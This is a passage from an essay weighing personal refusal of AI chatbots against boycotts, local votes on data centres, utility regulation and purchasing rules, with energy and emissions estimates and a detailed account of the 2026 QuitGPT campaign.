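*Against Market Complicity*, an essay from an association of Christian economists, rejects the whole approach. It argues that trading with someone doesn't make us responsible for decisions we have no power to make. Grok's users didn't decide how to run xAI's turbines. But a dealer who knowingly buys stolen paintings doesn't decide to rob anyone either, and still does wrong by giving the thief a market. Customers are responsible for their decision to buy, though that is a much smaller matter than the seller's conduct.

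### Injustice without a culprit

Injustice can arise without anyone behaving badly. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young calls this structural injustice. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer converts the building. Sandy can't find another flat she can afford within reach of her job, and she faces homelessness even though the landlords and agents she deals with all follow the ordinary rules. Electricity bills can create a similar injustice when a data-centre company asks for a connection, a utility builds it, a regulator applies its usual formula, and poor households end up paying part of the cost.

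Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is for future action, not blame for the past, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others. By that standard, a university with thousands of AI accounts should do more than a student with one.

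In *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, Sharma (2025) applies Young's ideas and Maeve McKeown's later work to the minerals and low-paid labour that go into AI. Sharma holds big technology companies morally responsible because they have the power to change their supply chains. In Sharma's view, ordinary people have only a political responsibility to help bring about change, though Sharma also suggests making AI smaller and using it only where necessary.

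Young's account gives little support to refusal in particular. Someone who uses a chatbot and helps change a regulator's formula does more of what Young asks than someone who refuses AI and does nothing else. Refusing may still be worthwhile as part of a wider effort.

### What if everyone did it?

A popular moral test is to consider what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. If all 8 billion people were light chat users, they would use about 18 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 4% of what the world's data centres used in 2025, so light chat passes easily. If they all ran agents as much as the professional in the earlier examples, they would use about 8,800 TWh a year, more than a quarter of the electricity that the International Energy Agency expects the world to use in 2030. Running agents all day therefore fails the test, at least with today's efficiency and power stations.

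But the test is too crude to settle the matter. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but there is nothing wrong with being a dentist. Some people can run agents all day because most people don't. A critic who objects to them would have to argue that they take more than their fair share.

Kant's version examines the principle behind an act instead of adding up what everyone would do. Suppose a user's principle is "I may ignore any harm if my own contribution to it is negligible." If everybody adopted it, nobody would have to do anything about climate change, so it looks like a bad principle. But chatbot users could instead act on a principle that everyone could follow, such as using AI where the benefit clearly exceeds the expected harm and keeping their total emissions within a fair limit. The test therefore counts more against a common excuse for using AI than against using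 it.

### Conscience and integrity

Big Medium, a design studio's website, describes a New York Times advice column in which a reader finds AI so immoral that he sees no ethical use for it. The columnist asks him what his goal is in refusing. He might answer that he wants to live by his convictions, whatever the companies do.

In *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, Mills and Saprai (2018) defend boycotts on this ground. They describe Steve Bloomfield, a journalist who stopped supporting his football club, Aston Villa, after it signed a player known to have used racist language. Bloomfield didn't expect the club to change its mind. They argue that if a boycott were justified only when it was likely to work, each person's right to take part would depend on what other customers did. People would also need to know things about a company's plans that outsiders rarely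 know.

Mills and Saprai are mainly concerned with a customer who signs a contract and then learns that the company is doing wrong. They think that conscience can sometimes justify breaking the promise. Most people who refuse to use AI have made no such promise, so they do not need this argument to abstain. It could matter more to an employee whose job requires AI, though colleagues may have to do extra work if the employee refuses.

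Mills and Saprai also explain why people who know the same facts may have different reasons to refuse. Everyone has some reason to object to testing cosmetics on animals, but a person who became vegetarian because of cruelty to animals has an extra one, since buying such cosmetics would conflict with a commitment that already shapes their life. Similarly, someone who has campaigned for years against a local gas plant may have more reason to avoid a company that runs data centres on gas than a neighbour who has never thought about the plant.

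This kind of reason therefore can't support a universal duty. Even as a personal reason it has limits. Mills and Saprai require a sincere commitment that it is reasonable to hold, so a mistaken belief that every question uses a bottle of water isn't a good reason, however strongly someone feels about it. Integrity also can't create an objection where there isn't one already. The vegetarian has an extra reason to avoid the cosmetics only because cruelty to animals is bad. For a chat user, integrity can strengthen a weak objection to emissions or a better one to a particular company's conduct, but the user still has to defend that objection.

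### De Fine Licht's case against university bans

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, De Fine Licht (2025) asks what a single university ought to do given concerns about environmental damage, badly paid workers who help to train models, and students' privacy and learning. He considers arguments from making a difference alongside arguments from participation, and finds both too weak to justify heavy restrictions on students' use of AI. He notes that over 27% of America's leading research universities already discourage the technology.

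On the environment, de Fine Licht first argues that companies build general models for everyone, so one university's policy won't change how often they train them. He adds that models are becoming more efficient and that AI may reduce emissions elsewhere. If a university is still worried, it can pay to offset its emissions or choose suppliers that use cleaner power. (Hormio doubts that offsetting is a reliable way for individuals to meet their duties.) A ban may not reduce use, because students may keep using AI in secret. De Fine Licht expects this to hurt poorer and weaker students most, since they would lose guidance and access to licensed tools that protect their data.

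Some of his evidence on energy is unconvincing. He compares the electricity used to train one model, GPT-4, with the electricity used by some 145 million American homes, but training one model is a poor measure of an industry that now accounts for about half of the growth in American electricity demand. Efficiency gains have not stopped that growth. He also cites an estimate that AI produces text or images with 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than a person doing the same task. This has the same flaw as Masley's argument about chatting, because most of the person's emissions continue even if AI does the task.

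His argument is stronger for a single university, although he overstates it by calling the university's contribution effectively zero. If a university has 30,000 students and staff who are all heavy chat users, their use causes about $90,000 of expected harm a year. A completely effective ban would prevent perhaps $9,000 of that harm a year during the chip shortage and $45,000 afterwards. That is at most $1.50 per person, so a ban would do more harm than good if it deprived each of them of even a few minutes of useful help a year.

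De Fine Licht also considers whether other universities might copy one university's permissive policy. He accepts that Harvard or MIT could have this influence, and may therefore have stricter responsibilities, but doubts that less famous universities have much.

On participation, he argues that the wrongs critics describe come from the practices of particular companies and not from AI as such, so a university can look for better suppliers or use tools built on openly available models. Its main job is education, which it may serve better by teaching responsible use. He responds similarly when asking what would happen if every university did the same. A university that permits AI while pressing companies for better labour and environmental standards isn't acting on the principle that small contributions don't matter. He thinks universities may even have a duty to apply this pressure together,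 because AI companies want them as customers and recruit their graduates.

Finally, he argues that making computers and servers also involves environmental damage and exploited labour. If taking part in such a system were enough to require a ban on AI, universities would have to ban computers too, and could then do hardly any teaching or research.

The charge of inconsistency works against anyone who treats participation as decisive, however much people would lose by refusing. Participation could still be one reason to refuse. A university can say that it has the same kind of reason to avoid computers and chatbots, but that it can't function without computers and did function without chatbots until 2022. The comparison then depends on how much students and staff would lose without AI. That reply will weaken if universities come to depend on AI as they now depend on computers.

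Much of de Fine Licht's argument doesn't apply to a person's own refusal. He sets aside whether students do wrong by using AI. People who give it up don't push anyone into secret use or deprive poorer students of help, and they usually need no justification beyond their freedom to choose. A weak reason can be enough for them, whereas a university needs a strong one to restrict thousands of other people. His doubts about making a difference apply even more strongly to one person, who uses far less AI than a university. The comparison with computers also applies, since someone who refuses AI probably still uses a computer.

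### Flights, beef and streaming

Critics of refusal often ask why people who fly, eat beef and stream video give up chatbots. They say refusers should cut their larger emissions first, and for ordinary chat the figures support them. A return flight between New York and London emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger, as much as light chat emits in about 1,400 years. Eating one quarter-pound beefburger a week adds about 180 kg a year even on low estimates for beef, 20 times the heavy chat user's total. Streaming two hours of video a day uses nearly 60 kWh a year, including the television, more than twice as much as heavy chat.

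The professional's use of agents, however, emits 370 kg a year, which is twice as much as the weekly burger and more than a third as much as the flight, so giving up agents isn't a trivial saving.

Even for chat, the figures show only that flying less would do more good than refusing AI, not that refusing is pointless, since a person can do both. Which they put first matters only if one sacrifice uses up the money or willpower needed for the other, or if giving up chatbots makes them feel entitled to a flight.

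It is also reasonable to start with what is easy to give up. *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026) calls abstaining from AI "pretty easy". The essay lists electricity use and the disruption of host communities last among nine reasons for refusing. Its author, who isn't a vegetarian in the ordinary sense, finds it simpler to refuse the whole category than to decide case by case. Someone whose parents live overseas would give up far more by not flying. However, people who find AI easy to avoid are often those who would have used it least, so the easiest refusals tend to save the least energy.

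A new practice may also be easier to halt than an old one. Many towns are already built around cars, and people have cooked dinner around meat for generations. Most people managed without chatbots a few years ago, and many of the gas plants planned for data centres don't exist yet. Once built, a gas plant can run for decades. This is a good reason to act early, but it supports collective decisions about construction better than it supports one person's abstention. The argument is also getting weaker as people get used to AI. Times Higher Education's *AI is here to stay* rightly objects that a practice's permanence is no reason to join it, though permanence would make stopping it less realistic.

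Giving up one thing and not another isn't in itself hypocrisy. Hypocrites pretend to follow a standard that they don't follow, or excuse themselves from a standard that they apply to others. *Why I don't use generative AI* openly lists chocolate, coffee and cod as things the writer consumes despite ethical doubts, which may be inconsistent but isn't a pretence. Lawford-Smith suggests that people who already do as much as morality can ask of them in one area are allowed to neglect another, and gives the example of someone who buys sweatshop clothes but puts all their effort into fighting climate change. The same principle would excuse a person who has stopped flying but uses a chatbot every day.

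What else a refuser must give up to be consistent depends on their reason for refusing. An objection to carbon emissions applies much more strongly to flights and beef. Someone who objects to the effects on people living near data centres can fly without contradiction, but streaming is harder to justify because it also relies on data centres. They could answer that AI is responsible for most of the recent growth in data centres' electricity use, or that they object only to companies with a bad record. Mills and Saprai's vegetarian is in a similar position with cosmetics, because a commitment that gives someone an extra reason to refuse one product also applies to similar products.

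The charge of inconsistency is strongest when refusers blame other people for using AI. If emitting 0.7 kg of carbon dioxide a year makes a chatbot user a wrongdoer, then a refuser who flies to London and back does over a thousand times as much wrong in one trip. Refusers can't avoid this by saying, as Bowman does, that causing any harm, however small, is wrong, because the flight is wrong by that rule too. *Generative AI vegetarianism* avoids the problem by criticising "systems, not people", and its author helps colleagues use AI tools at work.

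Refusers who fly have less standing to scold people who emit less than they do, and their claim to protect the climate by avoiding chatbots is hard to take seriously, though flying doesn't make their argument about AI false. The same is true of institutions. If a university with 30,000 heavy chat users banned AI to cut emissions, and half of the lost demand led to less computing, it would avoid about 135 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It could save as much by cancelling 135 return flights to conferences across the Atlantic, without restricting what students may use.

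## Boycotts, local politics and other ways to act on the same concern

Unlike a private refusal, a boycott is public, involves other people and makes a demand, so it can pressure a company even if the lost sales are small. Bad publicity can put off other customers and unsettle staff. Investors may see falling user numbers as a sign of weak demand, and a large campaign may convince politicians that voters want regulation. Boycotters may also persuade people around them that using the product is no longer normal, though nobody has measured this for AI.

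Research suggests that publicity matters more to a boycott's success than lost sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied nationally reported boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that about a quarter won some concession. Boycotts did better when they attracted a lot of coverage and when the company's sales or reputation was already falling. Most boycotts never reach the national press, so the overall success rate is probably lower.

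The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could choose another brand. Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign against several technology companies, similarly recommends boycotts that are "narrow and easy". Some famous boycotts were neither, such as the one in Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents walked or shared cars for more than a year in 1955 and 1956 to end segregation on the city's buses. Ease probably helps a campaign to recruit, but it has a drawback for anyone worried about data centres, because the easy choice is to switch to another hosted AI service, which also uses electricity.

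### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest AI boycott of 2026, QuitGPT, began over political donations. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump. On one version of QuitGPT's website, the activists list data centres' effects on the environment and electricity prices among their grievances. But they promise to end the boycott campaign once OpenAI's executives commit to ending their donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the campaign without changing its data centres.

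Ethical Consumer, which promotes the boycott, also cites electricity and water use as reasons to avoid every AI platform. It repeats the outdated claim that a ChatGPT question uses ten times as much electricity as a web search.

Nobody knows how many people have cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. The QuitGPT campaign had 17,000 pledges early in the year and claimed more than 2.5 million participants by March. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the second number included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared the news on social media. *Raving Against the Machine* later credited the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, which is hard to believe if the campaign was still counting the same way.

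Few people have a subscription to cancel. A study of 174 million American consumers' card payments, led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School, found that only 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service in April 2026 (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). If QuitGPT's four million supporters were typical, about 116,000 of them would have been paying, and their cancellations would cost OpenAI around $28 million a year at $20 a month. Supporters are probably more likely to pay than the average person, but even if all four million cancelled a subscription, OpenAI would lose $960 million a year. The five largest technology investors plan to spend over 700 times that on capital projects in 2026.

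Investors would also struggle to see the boycott in the subscription figures. Egan and colleagues found that the four providers they studied keep only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year, so most leave anyway. Supporters have still tried to reach investors. The historian Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, argues that investors in loss-making OpenAI watch its subscriber numbers closely. Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that OpenAI is considering selling shares to the public, which may make it more sensitive to bad news.

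The clearest result came after OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply AI to the Pentagon. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits to military use. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app. TechRadar's *'It just looked opportunistic and sloppy'* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was amending the contract to prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans.

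Customers were not solely responsible for OpenAI's renegotiation with the Pentagon. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of OpenAI's own employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that some researchers publicly criticised the deal. Lawyers questioned how enforceable the new terms were, and the terms did not address autonomous weapons. ChatGPT also kept growing, passing one billion monthly users in June, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026).

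The episode suggests that a company may respond quickly to a specific complaint when it has a popular rival and unhappy staff. It is less encouraging for people who want fewer data centres. Many protesters seem to have moved to Claude, and Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat the leading services as close substitutes. That makes it easy to punish one company, but customers who switch still need about as much computing as before.

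### When a boycott is fair

The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought that boycotts need special justification when people use them to change how society deals with a disputed issue. Many people assume they need none, because merely declining to buy from a company doesn't wrong it. In a democracy, Hussain argued, citizens should settle such issues by debating and voting, where each person has a roughly equal say. In a boycott, people with more money or better organisation have more power, and boycotters add an economic threat to their arguments. Hussain's objection doesn't apply to someone who quietly avoids a product, because that person isn't trying to force anybody to do anything.

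Other philosophers reply that boycotts are appropriate when ordinary politics excludes people or has become corrupt. The Montgomery bus boycott is the obvious example, since Alabama denied most of its Black citizens the vote. Tennesseans who live downwind of xAI's turbines in Mississippi can't vote there, which is a similar but much less serious exclusion. In Ohio, where residents can vote directly on data centres, a boycott needs more justification. A boycotter there could answer that companies already use their money to influence politics, and that a boycott only counters that influence.

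In *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser suggest five conditions for a justified boycott, adapted from the ethics of war. The cause must be morally important, and the boycott must have a plausible way of achieving its goal. Harm to the target must be proportionate, and harm to bystanders must be as small as possible. Boycotters should try persuasion first, and they should publish reasonable demands so that everyone knows what will end the boycott.

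A general boycott of AI over data centres does badly on the last condition, because no single company can meet a demand that the industry stop growing. It is also unlikely to succeed while other customers would use the computing capacity that boycotters give up. A boycott of Grok until xAI fits pollution controls to every turbine or shuts down any without them would satisfy both conditions much better. xAI could meet that demand, outsiders could check that it had, and Grok's users could switch to other chatbots.

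When a boycott has no clear end, people may continue it after the company has changed. In *Our dollar is our voice*, Dean (2026) recalls giving up KitKats for years over Nestlé's marketing of baby formula, then discovering that the boycott had ended before he joined it. He also describes listeners who left Spotify because they believed its chief executive had invested in a firm arming Israel, although the firm had no contracts there.

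Boycotts can hurt people who did nothing wrong. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, drivers who avoided BP filling stations mainly harmed the local owners, who had no control over the rig. A boycott of one AI company could similarly harm a small business whose product relies on that company's model. Boycotters may also pressure colleagues and classmates. Dean thinks it is fair to tell people about a company's conduct but warns against browbeating those who don't join, because they may value other things or have less money to spare.

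Joining a boycott could become a duty in some cases. Lechterman and colleagues cite Pickard's view that it is wrong to stay out of a boycott when the purpose is urgent, many people have joined and one more could be essential to its success. No AI boycott is close to that point. The philosopher Chakraborty (2026) argues that even ineffective boycotts can be good because they express admirable concerns. That may be a reason to praise boycotters, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to join.

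### Whether blaming users helps the companies

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that focusing on individual AI use moves responsibility away from companies and governments. They point to per-query energy statistics, proposals for carbon labels on AI products, and the advice to stop thanking chatbots after Altman remarked on the cost of politeness. They find the focus on individuals especially unfair because chatbots suggest follow-up questions that encourage people to keep using them.

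Matthew Roling, an environmentalist who uses AI and runs a climate centre at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, reaches a similar conclusion. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), he says that companies and regulators should be responsible for limiting the damage, through standards for energy, water and the location of data centres. The small footprint of ordinary chat supports his view, and so does the fact that users can't choose where a company builds its data centres or how it powers them.

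Figures for single prompts can help companies by reassuring users. When Google announces that a reply uses five drops of water, a user may reasonably feel reassured, but the figure doesn't show whether the company's next data centre will drain a town's water supply. A single prompt is the wrong scale for judging that risk, whether the figure makes users feel guilty or reassured.

Maitra and colleagues also claim that moral talk about individuals often crowds out talk of political change. They cite the philosopher Matej Cíbik's example of campaigners who did better by calling for the abolition of slavery than by calling on owners to free their slaves. But British abolitionists used personal refusal as well. Thomas Clarkson, one of their leaders, estimated that about 300,000 people gave up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s, while the same movement was petitioning Parliament. The boycott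 clearly didn't stop people from demanding a law, though this doesn't show that it helped to pass one.

Modern evidence is mixed on whether smaller steps make people less willing to pursue political change. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in 2019 that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also support a rule that enrolled households in green electricity by default. Seth Werfel found that Japanese people became less willing to back a carbon tax after he asked them to tick off the ways they saved energy at home. But Margaret Willis and Juliet Schor found that Americans who shop according to their values tend to be more politically active than others. Their result is a correlation, and people who care a lot about an issue may do both.

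In Hagmann and colleagues' experiments, support for the tax recovered when people learned how little the green default would achieve. None of these studies is about AI, but the result may apply to refusers too. People who give up chatbots may well lose interest in politics if they believe they have done their part. Knowing that they have saved only 2 kWh a year gives them less reason to stop there.

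Refusal has already led some people towards collective action. A QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab that students had contacted the campaign about petitioning their universities to cut ties with OpenAI. But most political opposition to data centres doesn't seem to depend on refusal. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the November ballot measures opposed data-centre development. A June survey cited by TechSpot found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. If voters there use chatbots at the same rate, at least a quarter of them both used one and voted against data centres.

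Using AI while voting to restrict data centres is not necessarily hypocritical, though Cyrus Beschloss, whose company sells data for training AI, treats it that way. A driver can vote for cleaner exhausts without giving up the car. It is harder to defend voters who want a data centre moved somewhere else while they keep using it.

### Bans, pauses and the 2026 votes

American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and chose the more restrictive option in 40. The table groups the results from Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

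| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned large data centres, or nearly all | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Refused to rezone land or allow data centres on it | 5 |
| Applied zoning rules to areas that had none | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain large developments | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 |
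| Rejected terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 |
| Opposed data centres, or declined to support them, in votes with no legal force | 9 |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against the stricter reviews. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the proposal wouldn't have affected the large data centre the town had already approved, and that the mayor denied the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

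Voters also favoured limits in all six measures decided earlier in the year, including one that required voter approval for tax incentives in Port Washington, Wisconsin. On 1 December, however, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed up to $55 billion of bonds for a data centre, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Builders were already at work on the site. McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the vote was about financing, not directly about whether to build.

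These votes are a more direct way to stop a data centre than refusing to use AI. Suppose a resident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding whether a 100-megawatt site goes ahead, and that nine-tenths of the capacity would move elsewhere if the town said no. The resident's vote would avoid an expected 10 kilowatts of capacity:

100,000 kW × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10 kW

Running agents all day takes up about 250 watts of grid connection. If half of the lost demand leads to less construction, a professional who gives them up avoids 125 watts. The vote would avoid 80 times as much. Most measures in November passed or failed by wide margins, so a single vote was usually much less likely to decide the result. Organising may matter more than voting. In Clarksville, 425 signatures were enough to force each referendum, and Mahoney reports that citizens started more than half of the November measures.

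Local bans have some of the same weakness as refusal, because a company can build elsewhere. Residents who block a site escape its noise and exhaust, but people near the replacement site may get them instead, and the carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever it is emitted. Some of the Ohio bans came before any company had proposed a project there. As long as the supply of chips is the industry's main limit, blocking a site may only change where the chips go. But if enough towns pass bans, suitable land and grid connections could become the main limit, and bans would then slow construction overall.

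Statewide rules are harder to avoid than local ones, but also harder to pass. Legislators in at least 11 states had proposed temporary bans by May, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Campaigners in Ohio wanted to ban new data centres above 25 megawatts and needed 413,487 signatures to reach the November ballot. Every data-centre measure Americans had voted on by mid-November was local, so the Ohio proposal didn't get a vote. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws.

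The elections may change that. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists incoming governors in Georgia and Maine who have called for a pause on construction, and an incoming governor in Texas who urged her predecessor to impose one. Political groups aligned with the AI industry spent millions of dollars with little success. Ruddock accepts that one issue rarely decides state and national races, so these wins are weaker evidence of opinion on data centres than the local measures are.

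### Rules on costs, disclosure and purchasing

Utility regulators can help people whose bills have risen because of data centres in another county by changing who pays for new lines and power plants. A local ban doesn't help these people. In Georgia, voters elect the five members of the commission that regulates utilities. Democrats won two of the seats in 2025, when anger over data centres' effect on bills was a major issue, and a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. The new majority can decide how to divide the costs among everyone the commission's rules cover, but it isn't yet known whether it will lower anyone's bill.

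Disclosure would make the other options work better, though it doesn't reduce harm by itself. Residents could cite a site's actual water use in negotiations, and customers could compare companies. Roling is sympathetic to trade secrets but argues that air and water are common goods, so the public needs to know what data centres take from them. Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, but it publishes only combined totals, which are little help to someone living beside a particular site.

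Large customers can ask for information that the law doesn't require. Roling once worked with a video-game producer that chose its cloud supplier partly by the carbon intensity of the supplier's data centres, and he thinks companies buying AI could do the same. A university's contract could, for example, require the provider to report emissions based on the local grid, keep working pollution controls on every generator, and pay the full cost of grid upgrades. The university could credibly threaten to switch providers because the leading services are close substitutes. One university is a small customer, so a group buying together would have a better chance.

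Purchasing conditions avoid the main drawback of a ban, since students and staff keep the service. They also give the supplier specific requirements to meet. Their weakness is that a company can meet them without reducing its overall impact, for instance by assigning its cleanest data centre to the university's account and sending other customers' work to the dirtier ones. A useful contract would therefore cover all the company's data centres.

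### Switching, cutting down and running a model at home

Switching to another provider is easy for most people, so it is a sensible response to a problem at one company, even though companies' records are hard to compare. It won't reduce emissions much unless the new provider uses cleaner power or less of it.

Cutting out the most energy-intensive uses saves more electricity than avoiding chatbots for small questions. The heavy chat user described earlier uses 72 Wh a day, and ten answers from a reasoning model account for 47 Wh of that. Getting those ten answers from an ordinary model at 0.3 Wh each would save 44 Wh, or about 60%, and the person would still have asked every question. A professional who halved their use of agents would save around 550 kWh a year, as much electricity as 250 light users account for. (As with refusal, some of the freed computing would go to other people.)

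Some people run an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, on their own computer. Their requests no longer go to a data centre or count towards the company's usage figures, and they pay for all the electricity themselves. This doesn't necessarily save energy. To write each word, a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory. A data centre can do that once for dozens of people's replies, whereas a home computer does it for one.

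Whether running a model at home uses less energy than a hosted service depends on the machine. Suppose a desktop with a powerful graphics card draws 400 watts and generates 40 tokens a second. A 400-token reply takes 10 seconds and uses 1.1 Wh, nearly four times as much as a typical hosted answer. An efficient laptop drawing 40 watts might take 20 seconds and use 0.2 Wh, slightly less than the hosted answer, but it would have to run a much smaller model that makes more mistakes. A desktop left idling at 60 watts for eight hours uses 480 Wh, enough for 1,600 hosted prompts.

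Buying new equipment to run a model at home makes little environmental sense for a light user, because manufacturing a graphics card probably causes more emissions than ten years of light chatbot use. A home model suits someone who already owns a capable machine and objects mainly to the companies or to the effects of data centres on their neighbours. They would still depend partly on the industry, since somebody trained the model in a data centre.

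### What refusing costs

For frequent users, the main drawback of refusing is losing a useful tool. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) measured the value of generative AI by finding out how much people would need to be paid to go without it. Frequent users wanted the most, and using AI at work also raised the amount. The total value to Americans was well above what companies earned from them. Frequent users would therefore often save the most energy by refusing, but also lose the most.

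The loss at home may be different. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing records from 2021 to 2024 and found that adopting generative AI led households to spend more time on leisure sites and no more or less on productive tasks online. They may have got more done in the same productive time, but browsing records can't show that. A refuser might lose some free time or help with chores, though some people would be glad to spend less of their evening online.

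People have less choice about using AI at work or in their studies, because an employee who refuses can lose a contract and a student can lose marks. Refusing can also reduce a person's influence. A teacher who has never used a chatbot will find it harder to advise a school on which one to buy or to spot a supplier's false claims, though experience of doing without AI is also useful to the school.

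Losing access to AI can be more than an inconvenience for disabled people. The app Be My Eyes, for example, uses hosted AI to describe photographs to blind people, who might otherwise have to wait for a sighted person's help. An institution that bans AI needs an exception for uses like this, because refusing them would save very little energy and the loss to the person could be large. People should not have to disclose a disability in front of others to get the exception.

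Complete refusal is also close to impossible. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article supplied by a marketing firm, concludes that people can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps but can't avoid the AI inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Much of that software is older than chatbots and needs less computing power, and people can end up using it without having chosen to. When a search engine writes an AI summary for every query, scrolling past the summary saves no energy because the data centre has already generated it. People can avoid that energy use by switching to a search engine that lets them turn the summaries off.
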